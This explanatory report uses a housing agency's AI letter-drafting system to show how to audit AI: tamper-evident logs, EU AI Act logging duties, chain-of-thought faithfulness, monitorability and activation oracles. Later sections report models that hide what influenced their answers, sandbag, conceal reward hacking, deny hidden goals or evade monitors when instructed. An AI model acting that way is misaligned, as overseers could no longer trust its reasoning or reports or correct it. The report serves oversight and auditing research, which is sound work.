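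Suppose complaints about misread leases rise in May. The logs of the letters show that every affected draft came from version 8 of the agency's prompt. The change record shows that a manager approved version 8 on 12 May and waived the usual test on leases for two weeks. Without these entries, the agency would have to reconstruct what happened from emails and people's memories, as in Ojewale and colleagues' invented case about a bank's mortgage chatbot.

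They caution that such a record shows the order of events but not their causes. Complaints might have risen in May because a large landlord introduced a new lease. The agency could find out by running the same leases through versions 7 and 8, but only if it kept the inputs, both prompts and access to the model.

### Finding letters that are missing from the log

A log is complete if it contains every event it should. Suppose the agency's mailing company posted 10,000 letters in a month and the log contains 9,960. Nobody reviewing the log later will find the other 40, whether they sample letters from it or search it for letters produced by a faulty prompt.

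A log that covers 99.6% of letters can still give a misleading error rate, because the missing letters may not be typical. For instance, the logging software might fail on very long leases, and the drafting system might misread the same leases. In the worst case, all 40 missing letters are wrong. The log would then contain only 160 of the month's 200 errors, and an auditor who checked every logged draft perfectly would calculate an error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%.

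The agency should compare individual letter numbers as well as totals. If 30 of the 9,960 log entries belong to drafts the agency never posted, the log covers only 9,930 posted letters, and 70 are missing instead of 40. The list for comparison has to come from outside the drafting system, such as from the mailing company, because a fault that stops the system from logging a letter could also stop it from counting it. The agency can then retrieve the missing letters, have an official check all of them by hand, and find out why the software did not log them.

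The same comparison works within a single case. If the payment register's own records show four lookups for a tenant and the drafting system's log shows three, the log is missing one.

Some gaps are harder to interpret. If the log contains no second check of a letter, nobody may have made one, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit entries at the start and end of each phase may help, though they consider the problem unsolved. The agency could have its software write "no second check required" where that applies, so that a blank always indicates a fault.

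### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Claw Times, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring once it is on the market, and allow organisations using it to monitor its operation. Article 12 does not prescribe a format or a general list of details to record, so the agency would still have to decide whether to log first drafts or officials' initial judgments.

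Two further articles of the EU AI Act cover how long to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

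None of these duties applies yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the December 2027 date would probably apply to the housing agency. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products such as machinery and medical devices.

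Six months would be too short for the tenant who appeals after a year, so it is hardly a suitable period for benefit decisions. Under the Act, though, the agency decides what is suitable. California's rule is clearer because it requires the draft to be kept as long as the report. A benefit agency might similarly keep each log until the time for appeals has passed and any open case has ended.

The condition that logs be "under their control" could also matter a lot. When a reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-assisted reports, the department struggled to find them. Axon, which had been tracking them internally, exported the data. The housing agency should make sure its contract gives it the same access before it needs the logs for an appeal.

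### Why a recorded approval is weak evidence

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says organisations often point to an org chart as proof. It recommends documenting the named reviewer instead, along with her authority to decide, what should prompt her to intervene, where she sends doubtful cases, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

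Even with all this in place, a log entry that an official approved a letter at 10:42 shows only that someone clicked a button in her account. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a doctor who overrules an AI recommendation. She asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the doctor saw, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether the doctor could still intervene. In a reply, Royce Priem points out that nobody can reconstruct what the doctor saw or whether the doctor could intervene unless software captured it at the time. At the agency, an official might approve a letter at 16:05, five minutes after the mailing company collected it. The log would show an approval even though she could no longer stop the letter.

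Safeguards that require people to read AI output can also fail. Axon told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers bypass safeguards against submitting AI-written reports unread. This had happened at least three times.

The agency can learn more by logging which documents an official opened, how long she had them open and what she changed. These logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If she approves 40 letters in ten minutes without opening a lease, she has not checked how the system read the leases. But if she has a lease open for three minutes, she may be reading it or doing something else. The agency still needs seeded errors to find out whether her reviews catch errors.

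### Storage, privacy and the monitoring of staff

Storage would cost the agency little. If the text in each letter's log took up 300 kilobytes, a month's logs would need about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Searching the logs would take more effort, because at 30 entries per letter they would grow by 300,000 entries a month. Ojewale and colleagues warn that large systems can generate millions of entries, so auditors need software to summarise them and pick out anomalies.

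Privacy is a more serious objection. A housing file can contain a tenant's income, illnesses and family circumstances, and a full log creates a second copy that someone could steal or misuse. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible, with redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access. They also suggest storing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the same one the system used. But a hash doesn't contain the text, so if the log held only a hash of the first draft, the auditor could not see what the official had changed.

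Nian and colleagues likewise recommend selective recording, redaction and encryption, and argue that poor design is no reason to give up on auditing. But they concede that they have not established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Any detail that the agency omits for privacy may be the one needed to check a rule. The agency could keep the full text under restricted access until the time for appeals has passed, then delete it and retain only what it needs for statistics, such as the model version and the type of error.

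Officials also have reason to object. A log that can expose careless approvals also records how fast each official works and when they take breaks. If managers used it to rank staff by speed, officials would have an incentive to read less. If managers counted opened leases instead, officials could open every lease without reading any. Ojewale and colleagues insist that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to them should be proportionate and itself logged. The agency might agree with its staff to examine one person's activity only when investigating a particular letter, and otherwise to report figures for whole teams.

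## Storing logs so that changes show

The log of the 640-euro letter includes the payment register's reply to the drafting system: one payment in March. In an ordinary database, an administrator could change "one" to "two" months later. A tribunal would then blame the register for an error that the drafting system made.

Logging software for AI agents seldom shows whether a stored record has been changed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that would reveal such a change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) notes that Article 12 of the AI Act does not require logs to reveal changes.

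A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes, even if they could not have prevented them. The basic methods are decades old and need little computing power, but they work only if someone the administrator does not control keeps a small piece of information.

### Hash chains

Hashes, the short codes that can stand in for private documents in a log, can also reveal changes to the log itself. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code whether the text is one word or a tenant's whole file. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The function is public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

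If the agency stored a code beside each log entry, an administrator who changed an entry could replace its code too. A hash chain makes this harder because the software calculates each code from both the entry and the previous code. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original code | Code if entry 2 says "two payments" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drafting system asks the register about March | 3f9a | 3f9a |
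| 2. The register replies: one payment | b07c | 9c15 |
| 3. The drafting system writes a demand for 640 euros | 51e8 | e7a3 |
| 4. An official approves the letter | d264 | 08bf |

Suppose the administrator changes entry 2 but not the codes. An auditor who recalculates the second code gets 9c15 instead of b07c. If the administrator replaces that code too, the third no longer matches, because the software calculated 51e8 from b07c. To hide the change, the administrator has to replace the last three codes.

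If he controls the whole log, he can do that in a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, so an auditor who has only the log cannot distinguish it from the original. She can detect the change if she wrote down the original fourth code, d264, on the day of the letter, because the fourth code is now 08bf. The agency should send its latest code every evening to someone the administrator cannot influence. Each code covers every entry before it, but he could still rewrite anything the software has logged since the agency last sent a code.

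Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They edited or deleted single entries at ten positions, and the chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last entry because, in their design, each entry's code is stored in the next entry, and the last entry had none after it. They also continued the log from ten points with a second version of events. The chain alone revealed none of these forks, but codes published earlier revealed all ten.

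A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, adds some protection. Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels: no protection, append-only (the software accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones), hash-chained, and signed. However, an administrator who has the key can rewrite the chain and sign it again, so even a signed log needs an earlier code stored elsewhere to reveal the change.

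Some loggers reduce this risk by changing the key constantly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger for ordinary computers that replaces its key after every entry and overwrites the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon finds only the current key and cannot produce valid codes for the morning's entries. The auditor holds the starting key and can calculate all the others from it. In some earlier loggers, an intruder could still delete the latest entries and put back an older code that the logger had stored in readable form. Nitro encrypts its stored codes to prevent this.

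### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check because, as *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* explains, verifying an early entry means recalculating every link between it and the end. At 300,000 entries a month, an auditor checking the letter a year later would have to recalculate about 3.6 million links.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining codes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the software calculates a code for each entry, then one for each pair of codes, then one for each group of four entries, and finally one for all eight, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

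Suppose the register's reply is now entry 3 of eight, and the auditor saved the root on the day of the letter. To prove that the reply was in the log, the agency gives her the text of entry 3 and three codes:

| The auditor has | The agency supplies | She calculates |
|---|---|---|
| The code for entry 3, from its text | The code for entry 4 | The code for entries 3–4 |
| The code for entries 3–4 | The code for entries 1–2 | The code for entries 1–4 |
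| The code for entries 1–4 | The code for entries 5–8 | The root |

If her result matches the saved root, the log contained entry 3 in exactly that wording. If the agency had altered the text, it would need three other codes that led to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

Each time the log doubles, the proof needs only one more code. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 codes, and one for a year of the agency's entries needs 22. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two methods for a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contained one randomly chosen event, while the paper's tree needed 3 kilobytes.

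The proof also protects other tenants' privacy, because the auditor sees codes instead of their entries. The software should add random characters to short entries, since someone could otherwise guess the text and test whether it produces the code.

Separating the codes from the text also makes it easier to delete personal data once the time for appeals has passed. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details such as times and tool names in the log. They encrypt the full text and store it elsewhere, with a separate key for each event. Without the keys, nobody can read the text, but the log still passes every check. To delete text this way, the agency would have to destroy the individual keys and also destroy or replace the batch key from which the software calculated them. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data-protection law.

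### Proving that a log has only grown

An auditor also needs to know that the agency has not rewritten old entries while adding new ones. Suppose she saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The agency sends her three codes, for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. She calculates the old root from the first two codes and the new root from all three. If the results match the root she saved and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged, because the same codes for them went into both roots. If an administrator had altered entry 3 after she saved the old root, the code for entries 1–4 would be different, and no single set of codes could produce both roots.

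Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof. The same idea is called a consistency proof in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. If a company issues a certificate for a bank's website to a fraudster and the certificate appears in a log, the bank can find it. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same structure to the actions of AI agents and reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

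These proofs are useless if nobody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log keeper who knows nobody will check a particular code can tamper with the entries it covers. At least one auditor should check each code, but they don't all have to. At the agency, the outside auditor's computer could request a growth proof every night, along with inclusion proofs for a few random entries.

### Different versions for different readers

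A dishonest agency could keep two versions of its log, one recording the register's reply as "two payments" for the tribunal and the other recording it as "one payment" for the auditor. Each version would have its own root and pass every inclusion and growth proof, as long as the agency always showed each reader the same version. Neither reader could detect the deception alone, but comparing their roots for the same day would reveal it.

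To let readers compare codes, Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share the codes they receive, or that the log keeper publish each code where everyone sees the same one. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised the danger and wanted readers to exchange codes, but left the method to later work.

NovaFabric, which records the runs of AI agents, instead relies on witnesses, independent organisations that sign each new root before readers accept it. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs the next one only with proof that entries have been added to the log since then and none changed or removed. For the housing agency, the witnesses might include the national audit office, a university and a tenants' association. They would receive only codes, so they would learn nothing about the tenants, but they could not judge whether any letter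 was right.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two versions of the log would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, where *k* is more than half of *n*, getting both versions accepted takes at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. Requiring four signatures out of five raises that number from one to three, but readers would then have to wait for a new root whenever two witnesses were offline.

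Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. They project that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, based on usage on a test network and assumed prices. At the lower rate, the agency would pay about $7 a month.

They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. Otherwise a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Tenants and housing agencies already have tribunals and public auditors, so the agency probably does not need a blockchain.

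### Who may write, read and delete

If the administrator overwrites entry 2, the auditor can use the hashes to show that the wording changed but cannot recover the original from them. The agency therefore needs a second copy of the log on another system, and it should also make the log difficult to tamper with.

Separation of duties means that no one person or system can carry out every step of a sensitive task. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, traces the idea to accounting and cites two controls from the American standards body NIST: AC-5 on separating duties and AU-9 on protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. The agency might divide access to its log like this:

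| | Add entries | Read entries | Delete entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting system | Yes | No | No |
| Its administrator | No | Yes | No |
| Log keeper | No | Yes | After the retention period, with a second person's approval |
| Auditor | No | Yes | No |

Nobody can change an entry. If one is wrong, the drafting system or the program that feeds the log adds a correction that refers to it.

The log keeper should work outside the control of the people who run the drafting system, with separate administrators and passwords. In Jing's design, the agent cannot write to the files that hold the log, the rules or the program that enforces them, and an independent auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing also cites a warning that separation can fail when agents approve each other's requests. For example, if the log keeper used a second AI agent to handle deletions, and that agent accepted requests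 from the drafting system, the drafting system could get log entries deleted despite the permissions in the table.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider such storage sufficient for a purely internal audit when it is combined with a hash chain. But Crosby and Wallach note in their conference slides that the security of write-only hardware depends on its working correctly. The agency would still need an outside code to detect a malfunction.

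An intruder may also find it easier to switch logging off than to alter the log. An empty hour at night looks the same whether the system was idle or someone had stopped the logger. The software could add a "still running" entry every minute to distinguish the two cases. The log keeper's computer should raise the alarm when these entries stop, because an intruder who controls the drafting system could silence an alarm there.

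The agency also has to decide whether letters can go out while logging is down. NovaFabric never holds up the agent it observes, so when its local buffer is full, it drops or summarises events. Some hardware-based loggers instead make the computer wait until they have stored each event. Waiting would be unacceptable for software that controls a ventilator, but a benefit letter can usually go out an hour later.

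### Speed, and losses under load

Making a log tamper-evident adds very little time per entry. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its software takes 22.42 microseconds to record an event in a hash chain, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to an unprotected list. That is 93 times as long, but the agency's 300,000 monthly entries would take less than seven seconds in total.

The full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues takes a median of about 48 microseconds and uses 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Roughly one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the software also closes a batch and signs its root.

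In both cases the developers tested their own software, often with artificial events. Their results are similar enough to show that hashing will not slow an agency down, but they provide much less evidence about whether a log stays complete when many programs write to it at once.

Jing's log recorded everything when events arrived one after another. With two programs writing at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. At the eight-program rate, the agency would lose about 94,000 entries a month. A lock that let only one program write at a time, and made it wait until the entry was on disk, reduced the losses to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when reading the log, so finding them required a separate count.

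Zhao and colleagues, who built Nitro, measured losses on ordinary computers under extreme load. They ran seven stress tests, including one that simulated a mail server, 30 times each.

| Logger | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost, across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptographic method added | Yes | 9.8% to 52.1% |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9% to 98.0% |
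| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The comparison between the two versions of eAudit is the most useful because it shows what happened when the researchers added protection to a logger designed without it. Nitro avoided most of the loss because the researchers designed its logging and cryptography together. They chose the tests and built the system that performed best, and the housing agency will never produce events at the rate they tested. Still, an organisation that adds hashing to an existing logger should test it at its own busiest hour.

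NovaFabric lost no records when 314 machines in ten regions sent them at once, but it never accepted more than 61.6 requests per second, even as the load rose ninefold. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. At 61.6 requests per second, it could accept the logs for a month's 10,000 letters in less than three minutes, if each letter's log arrived as one request. But a company with thousands of busy agents could build up a long queue, and NovaFabric would start to drop events if its local buffers filled up.

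Hashing does not reveal these losses if they occur before the software adds an entry to the chain, because the next entry links to the last one that arrived. To find them, the agency still needs to compare its records with the mailing company's letter numbers.

### False entries and missing ones

An intact chain can also contain false statements. If the drafting system misreports the register's reply as "two payments" when it writes entry 2, every later check will confirm that the entry is unaltered. Crosby and Wallach accept that someone can insert garbage into their log, and promise only that nobody can hide or change an entry unnoticed once it has been properly added. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later verification will detect. The risk of false entries is greater when the system being overseen writes them.

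An event can also bypass the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not guarantee completeness, since their recorder misses any action that doesn't pass through it. In NovaFabric's own tests, the software recorded every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through MCP, a common standard. But it captured only about 65% of the evidence that the ten test scenarios were meant to produce, because it does not yet record some kinds of events.

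One remedy is to have the other party to an exchange keep the record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a design called Notarized Agents, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt and publishes it in encrypted form to a log with witnesses. At the agency, the payment register would sign its reply of "one payment", and the drafting system could not alter the receipt or stop the register from issuing it. But the register could not issue a receipt for work that never reaches it, such as the drafting system's reading of a lease.

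## Using the model's own account and internal activity as evidence

A signed receipt can establish what the payment register returned, but no outside party sees how the drafting system reads a lease. The letter refuses benefit on the grounds that the tenant has a lodger, but her lease only allows her to take one with the landlord's consent. To find out how the system made this mistake, the agency can ask it, read its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), consult the log of its actions, or have specialists measure the activity inside the model (interpretability).

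| Evidence | What produces it | What it could add about the lodger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation afterwards | The drafting system, once the letter exists | The clause it gives as its reason | The reason may have played no part |
| Chain of thought | The drafting system, while it works | Steps that never reach the letter, such as a doubt about the clause | It can leave out what influenced the result |
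| Log of actions | Software around the system | Whether the system opened the right page of the lease | It doesn't show how the system understood the page |
| Internal activity | Measuring software | Signs that the model treated the lodger as a fact, even if no text mentions this | Somebody has to interpret the numbers |

The explanation and the chain of thought come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca had the same problem when they supported ChatGPT's citations with copies of the cases that ChatGPT had also produced. An explanation can still give a reviewer something to check. If it names a clause, a clerk can and should look it up, because GPT-5 often invented justifications in Verma's citation test.

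### Whether a chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer

To test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced a model's answer, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint, then ask it again with one, such as a remark that a professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would include it.

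Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced its answers. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did, so an agency can't assume that a larger model gives a fuller account.

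These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, compares the reasoning with the answer a user would see in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
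|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reviewer who read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the hints that the models acknowledged. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although 93% of its chains of thought did. The method was crude because keywords such as "source" or "pattern" can appear for other reasons, and some models might have chosen the wrong option without a hint. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap between reasoning and answers.

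At the agency, a caseworker's mistaken note about a double payment could act like one of these hints. If the chain of thought cites the note, the agency knows to check it, but the note may have caused the error even if the chain of thought never mentions it. The agency can test this by running the model on the saved file several times with the note and several times without it, then comparing the drafts. This test does not depend on the model giving a truthful account.

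The agency may not have the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examined suppliers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Summaries are also written by a model, and they can leave out a sentence that an auditor needs.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

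A monitor is a person or program that watches a model for misbehaviour, and monitorability is how well a monitor can work out what the model did and why. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol monitored Astra by answering questions about tasks Astra had carried out, such as whether a planted hint had changed the result. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Its score reflected both the cases it correctly identified and the harmless ones it correctly cleared.

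When the monitor had access only to the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. It usually did so with access to everything, too. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, but it remained in two sets of tests where a planted change shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought contained seemingly unrelated reasons.

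Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. In some tests, this reflected a real improvement, because Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Across the tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did much better than those that saw only actions, so the agency should keep the reasoning text where it can get it.

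OpenAI also measured how well each model could follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to write it all in lowercase. When the reasoning text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Although following such an instruction is harmless in itself, the more easily a model can shape its reasoning text, the less an auditor can treat that text as an unguarded record.

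In separate tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would try on its own. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence that it hid reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

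Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined small looped models. In several examples, additional loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the planted cue, though the reasoning still mentioned it. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is.

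A model's internal activity can contain information that its text lacks. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states formally that an ideal monitor's gain from seeing the activity as well as the text depends on how much relevant information only the activity holds. Real monitors are far from ideal because they first have to interpret the numbers that make up the activity.

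### How an activation oracle works

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Later layers use these numbers to compute what the model writes next. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* demonstrates the method on a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.

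For the letter about the lodger, specialists would proceed as follows:

1. They make a copy of the model that the drafting system uses, or of an earlier version of it. The copy can take in the original's activations because its own lists of numbers have the same length.
2. They train the copy to answer questions about activations from many texts, without showing it the texts. They know the right answers, so they can correct it.
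3. They run the drafting system on the tenant's lease and save its activations from a chosen layer.
4. They feed these into the copy and ask whether the model believes that the tenant has a lodger.
5. They compare the probabilities that the copy gives to "yes" and "no", then repeat the question with the options reversed, in case it favours the one it read last.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses nearly the same procedure to study whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. It takes activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

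The oracle can be wrong even if the specialists follow every step. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that oracles often just paraphrase the text near the activations, because most of their training consists of predicting nearby words. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help, they did little or no better than chance. This would be a serious problem with the lease, because the clause contains the word "lodger" and an oracle that mentions a lodger may only be repeating the clause.

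Results also vary widely between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an oracle on eight models that had learned to deny a hidden goal. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught between 6% and 99% of the lies, depending on the model. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained on activations from the original model, not from the eight altered versions.

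An agency that uses a model through a supplier's website can't do any of this itself, because the work requires access to the model's internals. It would have to rely on the supplier, or on an outside auditor with a right of access.

### Teams and agents that search for hidden objectives

Auditing experiments test whether investigators can find a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them detected the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the benefit of better access from differences in skill, and the same teams can't repeat the experiment because they already know the answer.

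*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a harder test, a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means hiding abilities by underperforming on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

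In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and measure their internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models and missing a sandbagger. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They classified two out of five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

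The probes, simple statistical tests for patterns of internal activity linked to deception, were more informative than transcripts and questions. They pointed to sandbagging in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms about harmless ones. Training on a single correct worked example worked best. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

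Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

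| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus other ways of prompting the model, which the agent operated itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus the same ways of prompting, with a second AI model generating varied inputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that reads or alters internal activity | About the same as chat only, on average; 22.3% with the worst tool |

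The internal tools helped with some types of model and hurt with others, which their average result does not show. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Internal measurements worked better than questioning in the British game but not here, so neither experiment justifies a general ranking of the two.

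Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. An internal tool gave a strong clue by pointing to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In other runs, misleading output distracted it from questions that would have worked. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

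However, ten guesses per run is generous. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident.

The housing agency's system might have a slight, hidden tendency to refuse tenants who sublet. Asking the system about it would probably achieve little. The experiment suggests first running a large and varied set of invented leases through the system, then using internal tools to investigate anything odd.

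### Oracles that inherit a blind spot

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it examines, or of a close relative, so it is hardly an independent check. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens when the copy already has the behaviour auditors are looking for (*Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*).

The researchers used two families of small models, one with a preference for Italian food and the other with a fixation on submarines in military contexts. Each family had seven members, which had learned the same behaviour through different training methods. The researchers built three oracles, one on a member of each family and one on a neutral model. They gave the models ordinary prompts unrelated to either subject, and an AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour from the oracles' descriptions.

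MINT Research read the approximate detection rates below from the published charts. They are for the better of two methods, which gives the oracle the difference between the examined model's activations and those of the model the oracle was built on.

| Oracle built on | Detection in Italian-food models | Detection in submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral model | 65% | 70% |
| An Italian-food model | 19% | 70% |
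| A submarine model | 57% | 3% |

Each oracle did poorly on the behaviour that it shared with the examined models and much better on the other one, so a general lack of ability can't explain the result. Subtracting one model's activations from another's may partly cancel out the shared behaviour, but the pattern was the same without subtraction, at lower rates overall.

They repeated the experiment with 20 larger models that each hid a secret word. When prompts asked for hints, an oracle built on the neutral model recovered 38.8% of the words, while oracles built on the word-hiding models recovered 21.6% of their own model's words. When prompts pressed for the word itself, the neutral model's oracle recovered 10.0% and the others recovered 3.1%.

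Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the cause is the oracle's training. An oracle is trained on questions about what distinguishes one text from another. If a liking for Italian food affects the activations for every text, that pattern never helps answer the questions, so the oracle learns to ignore it. It then ignores the same pattern in other models. They present this explanation as an intuition, not a proof.

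A month earlier, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, had found a similar blind spot using a different model and five secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle built on the unaltered model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles built on models with other secret words named it 71% of the time, and those built on a model with the same word 35%. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Simple probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, which fits the idea that an oracle learns not to report information that is always present.

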